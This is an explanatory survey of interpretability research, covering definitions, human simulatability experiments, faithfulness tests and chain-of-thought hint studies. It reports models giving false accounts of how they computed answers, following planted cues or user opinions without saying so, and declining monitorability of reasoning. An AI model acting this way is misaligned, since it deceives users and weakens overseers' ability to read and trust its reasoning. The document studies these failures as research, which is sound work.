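# Whether formal definitions of interpretability have changed what interpretability researchers do

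## What a definition of interpretability is, and how one could change research

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained model works or why it gives the outputs it gives. Much of this work is also called explainable AI. Some researchers distinguish the two terms, but *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses them interchangeably. An explanation is whatever a method produces to account for a model, such as highlighted words in a sentence, a diagram of internal parts, a line of English, or a simpler program that behaves the same way.

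Researchers have invented many ways to produce explanations without agreeing on what makes an explanation correct. Some have tried to fix that with exact definitions. Answering the historical question of whether those definitions changed anyone's work first requires some vocabulary.

### Networks, activations and explanations

Most of the models in question are neural networks, which compute their outputs through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input, such as a sentence or an image, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function (such as replacing negative numbers with zero) and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer produces the output. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular input are called its activations. Nobody writes the rules that the network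 ends up following. A training algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time so that the outputs on example data come closer to the desired ones.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that researchers can record every weight and activation in a model, and that the obstacle to understanding is complexity. Researchers can also perform an ablation, which removes or replaces part of the activations to see what the model does without them. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave their language model, Claude, a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it finished the couplet with "rabbit". They found the part of the activations that represented "rabbit" before the second line began. When they subtracted it, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they instead inserted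 the concept "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

Explanations produced after training, like this one, are called post hoc. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for this approach and presents a three-rule model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool for US bail and parole decisions that needs more than 130 factors. Nobody knows how to write a large language model as a short list of rules, so post hoc methods are often the only option for such models.

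Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of post hoc work that examines a network's internals most closely. Its practitioners try to reverse-engineer a network, using its weights and activations to work out what procedure it carries out, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the description. The field's aims have recently become more modest. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was turning to more pragmatic work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand a network's mechanisms to safety work that is likely to be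 useful sooner.

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found that the term "mechanistic interpretability" is used in four ways. The narrowest meaning covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, and the widest covers all of interpretability. One of the meanings in between refers to a community of people, regardless of their methods.

### Early definitions

The first attempts to define "interpretable" used ordinary language. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) started from a dictionary and defined interpretability as the ability to explain, or to present, in terms a human can understand. They added that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive.

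Doshi-Velez and Kim put most of their effort into evaluation, which they sorted by how far people take part. In application-grounded evaluation, specialists do their real job using the explanation. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether their diagnoses improve. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher scores the explanation on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few variables it uses. They thought this last kind was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy, so the value of a formal definition depends largely on the evidence from those experiments.

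Lipton was more sceptical. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he argued that researchers used "interpretability" for several different goals, including trust, hypotheses about causes, and fair decisions. Even "transparent" had three senses: a person could work through the model's whole calculation (simulatability), each part of the model had a plain meaning (decomposability), or the training algorithm came with guarantees, such as always reaching the same solution (algorithmic transparency).

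Lipton examined the common belief that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are more interpretable than deep networks. The belief is right if interpretability means algorithmic transparency. But no one can work through a linear model with thousands of inputs, and if engineers have heavily processed those inputs, the model's parts have no plain meaning either. A compact neural network may be easier to follow. So two people can agree on every fact about linear models and still disagree about whether they are interpretable. Lipton proposed that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should first choose a specific definition.

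Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, tried to supply a common vocabulary. They proposed three criteria: predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the data; descriptive accuracy, which is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned; and relevancy, which is whether the result gives a particular audience some insight into its problem. The scheme separates errors in the model from errors in the explanation of the model, which are easy to confuse. But it is still informal. Murdoch and colleagues define descriptive accuracy as the degree to which a method "objectively captures" the learned relationships, and two researchers who accept that wording could still disagree about how accurately the same explanation describes the same model.

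### Definitions, axioms and metrics

A formal definition removes that latitude by stating a condition exactly enough to determine whether, or how far, a given explanation of a given model meets it. Suppose someone offers a short list of rules, R, as an explanation of a network, M, that approves or refuses loans. One formal definition of a correct explanation is that R(x) = M(x) for every possible application x. Whether or not this is a good definition, it leaves no room for opinion about whether a particular list meets it.

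A metric is a procedure that returns a number. If the rules and the network make the same decision on 930 of 1,000 past applications, the score is 93 per cent. This score is usually called fidelity. It approximates the definition, but many metrics have no definition to approximate. For example, a researcher can ask volunteers to rate explanations from one to five without having said what a correct explanation would be.

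Axioms are conditions that every acceptable method has to meet, and many methods may meet them. Most of the axioms in this field concern feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) discuss an axiom called sensitivity. If an input differs from a reference input in a single feature, and the model's outputs for the two inputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. If the model's function does not depend on a feature, that feature must get a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues consider axioms like this meaningful sanity checks that still leave the correct scores undefined.

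They propose starting from what the user wants to know. If a doctor will read a high score as a sign that a feature goes along with the disease, then a method should give a non-zero score only to features that have a statistical association with the thing the model predicts. That sounds like a harmless addition to sensitivity, but a small example of theirs brings the two into conflict. Let y be the quantity to predict and x₂ a nuisance that is independent of y. The model sees x₂ and also x₁ = y − x₂. The best it can do is add them:

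x₁ + x₂ = (y − x₂) + x₂ = y

Raising x₂ by one while holding x₁ fixed raises the output by one, so sensitivity requires a non-zero score for x₂. But x₂ has no association with y, so the second condition requires a score of zero. No method can satisfy both conditions on this model. The same conflict can arise when a disease is associated with blood pressure but not with age, and the model still needs age to correct the blood-pressure reading. "Importance" can mean either that a feature matters to the model's calculation or that it is a sign of the disease, and age is important only in the first sense.

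Some definitions instead mark out a field. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that, among other things, trace a continuous causal chain from input to output and can be refuted. This helps in deciding which papers belong to the field, but it does not by itself settle whether a particular explanation of a network is right.

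### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be wrong about the model and still convince its readers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore separate faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people.

Anthropic's researchers found a neat case in simple arithmetic. They had Claude add 36 and 59. When they asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Its activations told against that. Two computations ran in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit, and the answer came from combining them. The written explanation is clear and correct as arithmetic, and it is a false account of what happened inside. It would even pass the loan-model definition above, because the school method and the network's method give the same sums wherever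 the network adds correctly. A definition that compares only inputs and outputs cannot tell the two procedures apart. (There is a catch: the verdict depends on Anthropic's own reconstruction of the computation, and the company acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of what goes on, even for short prompts.)

Rudin gives an example with higher stakes. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to approximate COMPAS, found that the approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation that uses race can reproduce the scores of a system that doesn't. COMPAS is proprietary, and Rudin says only that it may well not use race beyond those correlations. The case also shows how a metric can fail to capture the definition it is meant to measure. An approximation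 could get a high fidelity score on real people's records and still be wrong about whether the system uses race. Checking that the two agree on every possible input would reveal the mistake, because those inputs include pairs of imaginary defendants who differ only in race.

Usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether. Doshi-Velez and Kim, by contrast, treat better diagnoses by real doctors as strong evidence of success. They can both be right, because false explanations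 can still help doctors make better diagnoses.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and so use indirect proxies. The thesis notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### Three questions about a definition

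*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) argues that without a formal framework, nobody can objectively verify, compare or combine mechanistic explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed to fairness and privacy as precedents, where rigorous work flourished after researchers formalised their criteria. Rudin, however, holds that what counts as interpretable varies by domain, so no single definition could serve them all.

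Another difficulty is that deep learning itself got a long way on methods that had no theory. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found formal definitions of an objective in only 11 per cent of the papers they surveyed. They argue that deep learning could do without theory because predictive performance showed everyone what was working, whereas interpretability has no such signal. If they are right, a good definition should have visible effects on the field, which we can look for with three questions.

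**Did the definition guide the design of a method?** The answer is yes only if someone derived a training objective or an algorithm from the definition. Often the method comes first. LIME, a popular method, explains a network's prediction for one input by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near that input. Haufe and colleagues complain that LIME's inventors never defined which features were correct to highlight, and that the algorithm therefore became its own definition of importance. A definition written afterwards to fit an existing method may clarify the method, but it did not guide its design.

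A definition could change research by settling a disagreement, and the evidence would be that the parties changed position. A 2019 dispute over attention, the weights a language model gives to different words, shows how this can fail to happen. Jain and Wallace tested whether a model could make the same decision with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised the test and relied more on comparisons between whole models. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the two approaches to different assumptions about what faithfulness is, so neither side necessarily had to accept the other's results.

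**Did the definition expose a bad method or explanation?** This counts as a change in research if researchers dropped the method, or withdrew the claim, after it failed the test. A failure alone is weak evidence of change. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that researchers mostly used faithfulness tests to produce counterexamples, and they expected every method to fail eventually, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose information. If every method fails a test, researchers have no reason to drop one method and keep another because of it.

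Citations do not count as a yes to any of these questions. For instance, Simon and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretability has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. They cite a recent causal proposal, then list the informal assumptions that many researchers actually work from, which the proposal has not changed. Similarly, but on a larger scale, Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the usual definitions of mechanistic interpretability imply a search for causal mechanisms, yet as of 2024 the research seldom mentioned causality.

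This strict standard will miss some real influence. If a researcher abandons a half-built method after reading a definition it cannot meet, that influence leaves no published record. A definition from 2026 has had only months to change anyone's mind, compared with nine years for one from 2017, so finding no influence means less for the newer one.

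## Simulatability: whether a person can predict the model

Simulatability defines understanding by what a person can do with a model, but researchers use the word in two senses. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton uses it to mean that a person can work through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time. In most later experiments, it means that a person can predict the model's output, and an explanation is good to the extent that it improves those predictions.

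### Working through a model by hand

Lipton conceded that "reasonable" time is subjective, but human limits restrict how far people can disagree about it. It is less clear whether the whole model has to be small or only the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction, may contain thousands of questions even though any one prediction uses only a dozen. A person could then trace each prediction without ever taking in the whole tree. Lipton suggested splitting simulatability into two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the work per prediction.

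In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues had 1,000 people run small models by hand. Each person ran a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a tiny neural network, all of which gave yes-or-no answers, using worksheets for the arithmetic. Of the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried, 717 got the right answer for the tree, 592 for the regression and 556 for the network. Some people needed more than half an hour for the network.

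The same people then saw a slightly changed input and had to give the new output without redoing the calculation. They did as well as before on the tree (719 correct) and almost as well on the regression (579). On the network only 499 were right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. So people can carry out a network's arithmetic correctly and still be unable to predict how its output changes when the input does. This is a good reason to prefer the predictive sense.

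### Measuring the gain from an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim described two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then has to say what would happen if the input were different. Experimenters usually score either task by the gain in accuracy:

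gain = accuracy after seeing explanations − accuracy before

Suppose a loan officer correctly predicts a model's decision on 31 of 50 applications, and gets 34 right after reading some explanations. The officer's accuracy has risen from 62 to 68 per cent, a gain of 6 percentage points. The 68 per cent would mean little by itself, since the officer could already predict 62 per cent without the explanations.

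The formula for simulatability is exact, but its value depends on the readers, the inputs they see, how many examples they have studied and the task they are given, as well as on the model and the explanation. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), explanations that stayed stable across similar inputs helped people most with counterfactual simulation, while short ones helped most with forward simulation under time pressure. Simulatability is a formal definition only once a researcher has fixed all of these details, and two researchers can fix them differently.

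### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran what they describe as the first tests to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 trained undergraduates, who had all taken a computer science or statistics course. The students predicted neural networks' outputs on two tasks: judging whether a line from a film review was positive, and judging from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

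The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME listed the most influential words or attributes with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output would probably stay the same. The prototype method showed a similar known case. The decision-boundary method showed a series of edits that would flip the output. The fifth was a composite of the other four.

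In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. They could not consult the examples while predicting. In the original proposal, people instead see an explanation of the input whose output they are predicting. Under that design, a reader could copy the answer from a LIME explanation, because it includes the model's predicted probability. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's output for an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of its output for the original input.

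The table gives the gains in percentage points. The text and tabular columns each combine results from both tests, and the forward and counterfactual columns each combine results from both kinds of data.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | **11.25** | 5.70 | 5.25 |
| Anchor | 1.71 | 5.01 | 0.86 | 5.66 |
| Prototype | 3.68 | 1.68 | −2.64 | **9.53** |
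| Decision boundary | −1.93 | 5.27 | −0.92 | 2.48 |
| Composite | 3.80 | 0.33 | −2.07 | 7.36 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level. Even these are uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for LIME on tabular data runs from about 2 to 20 points. If no explanation had any effect, we would still expect about one of the twenty comparisons to reach significance by chance. The intervals for the other eighteen are wide enough to include a real gain of several points, so those results don't show that the explanations are useless. Hase and Bansal urged caution for this reason.

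One of their examples shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The edited review said "teary" instead. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave students no guidance about the edited one. With all the methods together, 7 of 13 responses were correct.

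The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that explanations with higher ratings led to better predictions. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings, yet the composite did not clearly improve predictions in any setting.

### Other experiments with people

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations helped 173 participants predict if a model would call a hotel review genuine or fake. During training, participants could also rewrite reviews and watch the model's output and the explanation change, which gave the explanations a better chance to help. None of the explanations clearly improved predictions, even for a supposedly interpretable linear model. Participants who saw that model's weights correctly predicted 54.5 per cent of its outputs, against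 53.1 per cent for those who saw no explanation.

Success at the rewriting task did depend on which explanation participants had seen. For BERT, a neural language model, participants without explanations flipped the output on 12.4 per cent of test reviews, compared with 31.6 per cent for those who had trained with a list of telltale words and 7.7 per cent for those with LIME. The word list came from a linear model built to imitate BERT, and it had not helped participants predict BERT's output. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few of a model's associations without knowing how the model combines them, and they recommend editing tasks over simulation for future studies.

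Explanations do sometimes help people predict a model. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, on 1,150 people. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. After the last of three training sessions, people who had seen heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1 per cent of the classifier's outputs, compared with 62.9 per cent for people who had seen none. Which part of the image mattered was nearly all they needed to know to predict this classifier. Heatmaps also helped people predict a classifier of leaves, but they did not help people predict when a classifier of everyday photographs would go wrong.

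In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested explanations that GPT-4 wrote for its own answers. With the explanations, 28 volunteers predicted the model's answers to altered questions slightly more accurately (63.4 per cent, up from 61.4), while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some volunteers abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

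People who can predict a model better do not necessarily make better decisions with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. People who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted its outputs best, and those who saw the weights of the eight-input model did worst. But the best predictors followed the model no more closely than other participants did, even though its estimates were better than their own. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights were also worse at correcting the model when it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. This difference essentially disappeared when the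 researchers pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had probably distracted people from noticing it.

### Cases that strain the definition

If a model classifies film reviews correctly 95 per cent of the time, a reader who ignores the explanation and judges each review well will predict about 95 per cent of its outputs without learning anything about the model. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal used test inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, so that a perfect judge of reviews would score only 50 per cent. Their test therefore no longer resembles ordinary use, where their two networks were wrong less than a fifth of the time. Arora and colleagues instead chose a task that people do poorly, detecting fake hotel reviews, at which human accuracy is only about 60 per cent.

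Suppose a loan model takes the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and someone explains it with a lookup table of its decision for every possible set of answers. Anyone who can consult the table will predict the model perfectly, even on altered applications, without knowing why it refuses anyone. Lipton's distinction helps here, because finding one row is easy, but nobody can take in the whole model from a table of 2²⁰ rows, or just over a million. Experimenters can also take the explanation away before the test, as Colin and colleagues did, so that readers have to remember a rule. That excludes the table, but it also penalises any correct explanation that is too long to remember. Some of Hase and Bansal's students complained that they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

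Suppose a model works out the right answer and then reverses it at random one time in ten. Readers who know this have a complete explanation of the model, but they can predict no more than 90 per cent of its outputs, and they could score that without the explanation by judging the reviews correctly. If the test is balanced so that half of the inputs are ones on which the model erred, nobody can beat 50 per cent, with or without the explanation. In a fairer test, readers would estimate how often the model errs, or their accuracy would be compared with the best possible. Real networks usually give the same output each time for the same input, but errors with no pattern that a person could learn would limit readers' accuracy in much the same way.

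### What the definition changed

Simulatability has seldom guided the design of a method, partly because an algorithm cannot easily consult people thousands of times during training. Slack and colleagues describe at least one exception, a 2018 method by Lage and others that included user studies in the procedure for choosing a model and kept the number of studies small. Lipton's sense of simulatability, in which a person works through the model by hand, still affects which models researchers choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. But a depth limit is a setting on an existing method, and statisticians were already building deliberately sparse linear models in the 1990s.

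Prediction tests had a clearer effect on evaluation. They helped researchers decide how to judge alternatives to heatmaps, though not how to build them. Colin and colleagues concluded that researchers should look beyond better heatmaps to other kinds of explanation. *CRAFT* (2022) introduced a method that explains image classifiers through the concepts they have learned, and its evaluation starts with a human benchmark of three scenarios. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) likewise treats the ability to predict a model as the mark of understanding it.

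The experiments have not settled much. Slack and colleagues' results support the common belief that trees are easier to follow than networks, but only for tiny models, and they accept Lipton's point that a small network may be easier to follow than a huge tree. Researchers dissatisfied with earlier experiments on explanations mostly redesigned the test. Colin and colleagues objected that Hase and Bansal had shown students the true answers and had always given the same students the round without explanations first, so improvement from practice could be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations.

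Prediction tests exposed weak explanations and showed that users' ratings are a poor guide to usefulness, but there is little sign that anyone dropped a method as a result. LIME was still a standard point of comparison in 2023, when Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour reported in *Proto-lm* that people could predict 90 per cent of their new model's decisions on film reviews, against 87.3 per cent with LIME. While predicting, participants saw the explanation, which consisted of the five training examples most similar to the input. Five favourable reviews strongly suggest that the model's answer was "positive". With randomly chosen examples, people scored 42.3 per cent, worse than chance, which suggests that they were following the examples and not judging the review. Hase and Bansal had designed their test to prevent this kind of leak three years earlier.

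Most researchers never run such a test. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7 per cent, and many of those only asked people whether they found the output explainable. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed studies mentioned only in the main text, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the figure at 7 per cent. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who surveyed a different set of papers, put the share at 11 per cent and suggest, on anecdotal evidence, that expense and delay deter researchers.

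The fees alone are not prohibitive. Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000, and Colin and colleagues put the price of testing one method in one scenario at $50. Precise estimates cost more because the uncertainty in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of responses. Cutting Hase and Bansal's margins from about 9 points to 3 would take around nine times as much data, or nearly 20,000 responses. Many researchers settle for much less data. The simulation test in *InterroLang* (2023), a system that explains language models through dialogue, had six participants, including four of the paper's authors. Other researchers have replaced human readers with language models, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) attributes to the difficulty of running human studies at scale.

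## Simulatability with language models as readers

Prediction tests become much cheaper when a language model replaces the human reader. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tried this on the explanations that language models write for their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 agreed that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. This sensible explanation would lead readers to expect GPT-4 to agree that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered no.

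### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation supports the counterfactual simulation task that Doshi-Velez and Kim described: predicting the model's answers to altered questions. For each altered question x′, the reader either infers an answer, h(x′), or decides that the explanation does not imply one. Let C be the set of altered questions for which the reader infers an answer, and let M(x′) be the answer the model really gives. Then

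precision = (number of x′ in C with h(x′) = M(x′)) ÷ (number of x′ in C)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two questions in C)

The second measure, generality, is needed because an explanation can be precise simply because it covers very few questions. "Humans do not eat meat" bears on a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork", so it is more general, whether or not it is precise.

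Language models wrote the altered questions. The two tasks were answering yes-or-no questions of general knowledge and picking the better of two replies to a post. People judged what the explanations implied on the first task, and GPT-4 did so on the second. To justify using GPT-4 in place of people, Chen and colleagues compared agreement scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the first task, GPT-4 agreed with people at 0.49 and people agreed with each other at 0.50. On the second, the scores were 0.30 and 0.27. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a reader as another person, though people often disagreed about what the explanations implied.

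The explanations had a precision of 77 to 84 per cent on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01, compared with 0.39 between different people's plausibility ratings). Hase and Bansal's students had also been poor judges of which explanations would help them. One weakness of precision is that it has no baseline, such as readers' accuracy without the explanation.

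### The hint test

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Since the answer follows from this text, Chen and colleagues expected it to be more precise than an explanation written after the answer, but they found no clear difference. Other researchers were already testing whether chains of thought are faithful, often by adding hints to the prompt.

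In a hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats the question with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the cue appears in the model's written reasoning as a reason for the answer. If cues change 200 answers and appear as a reason in 80 of those cases, the model scores 40 per cent.

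This amounts to counterfactual simulation with one altered input, the same question without the cue. If the reasoning doesn't mention the professor, a reader will wrongly predict that the model would have chosen B without the cue.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Individual models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of those cases. Across models, the rate was 53.9 per cent for hints that gave a user's opinion, but only 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

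These percentages are less exact than they look. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. The hint test is a metric without a formal definition until a researcher specifies what counts as acknowledging a hint. For now, a sentence such as "the user suggests B, and indeed B fits best" could be classified either way.

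Others object to the test's assumption that reasoning is unfaithful if it leaves out the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a network computes many things in parallel, so any step-by-step account has to leave some of them out, and a missing hint may show only that the account is incomplete. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When models were allowed to write more, they mentioned the hint more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. The evaluation organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that most safety analyses may not need reasoning that is faithful in every situation.

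Both objections count against calling the reasoning deceptive, but they count less against the prediction test, because a reader who lacks the decisive fact will mispredict the model whether the text is false or merely incomplete.

AI developers have had trouble using the test because it works only if the model takes the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which states that the company had no viable evaluation dedicated to faithful reasoning. They expect tests of this kind to stop working as models improve, but Young's hints changed thousands of answers, which suggests that such tests still worked on openly available models in early 2026. Developers also look at monitorability, which is whether someone reading the reasoning can catch particular kinds of behaviour. OpenAI calls preserving it a core goal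 of its research, but its report on GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a substantial decrease from earlier models.

### From a test to a training objective

Unlike people, a language model can act as the reader thousands of times during training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, took advantage of this to turn counterfactual simulatability into a reward. A second language model, the simulator g, sees an input x, the model's reasoning r and its answer y, and predicts what the model will answer to an altered input x′. The score for the reasoning is

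F(r) = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = M(x′), and 0 otherwise.

The training has five steps.

1. Make pairs of inputs. For the cue experiments, x contains a cue and x′ is the same question without it. For the generic experiments, a language model writes a related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least". Hase and Potts keep only those generic questions on which the model and the simulator disagree about the right answer, so the simulator cannot succeed just by answering the question itself.
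2. Run the model on both inputs.
3. Score the reasoning with F. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, which shows whether the reasoning helped or misled it.
4. Ask the model to rewrite any reasoning that scored 0, for up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly. In the cue experiments the rewritten text states outright that the cue influenced the answer. Successful rewrites become good examples, and the reasoning they replaced becomes bad examples.
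5. Train the model to produce the good examples and avoid the bad ones, then repeat from step 2.

Apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite, the loss for each pair of examples is

L = −R log p(good example | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(bad example | x))

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the reasoning and answer together. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator in step 3. Nothing in the loss discourages the model from following cues. It only rewards reasoning that reveals when the model has followed one.

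In one test question, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a donut her husband was saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but justified answering no by calling the matter minor, and did not state that the opinion had influenced the answer. After training, the model wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but would go along with the user. It still answered no, but a reader could now tell what it would have answered without the user's opinion.

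For cues, Hase and Potts scored how well the simulator could detect their influence:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A simulator that never reported influence would score zero, even if cues changed only a few answers. Training raised this score by about 35 points. Describing the test in the model's instructions worked less well, and one large model scored 25 points lower that way than its trained version did.

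On generic questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved about as much without seeing the reasoning, because training had made the model's answers more consistent, so some of the gain did not come from better explanations. On a fifth dataset, of general-knowledge questions, there was no gain.

The training also did little for cues that argue against an option, such as a fake programmer's comment marking an answer as incorrect. The score for these dissuading cues rose only from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for persuading cues. If the model had learned to report whatever influenced it, it should have reported both kinds. It seems to have learned something narrower, perhaps to notice and mention when the prompt recommends an answer. Hase and Potts suggest that another possible cause is language models' difficulty with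 negation. They also trained separate models for cues and for generic questions, and saw no transfer between the two.

### CHIVE and behaviour that nobody planted

The difference between 35 points and 2 suggests that success with planted hints is weak evidence about explanations in general. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to move beyond hints. Its system, CHIVE, looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary use and runs experiments to find the cause.

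CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second language model reads the responses and picks out odd behaviour. It then edits the prompt in various ways, runs the first model on each version and measures how often the behaviour recurs. Finally, a judge model checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause. An investigation costs about $1 to $2.

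In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma model to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first argument, then adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the two arguments a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic.

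Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out everything in between. The false claims involve edits that the investigating model had chosen to try, so these claims are not obviously wrong. The labels come from measured frequencies, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right.

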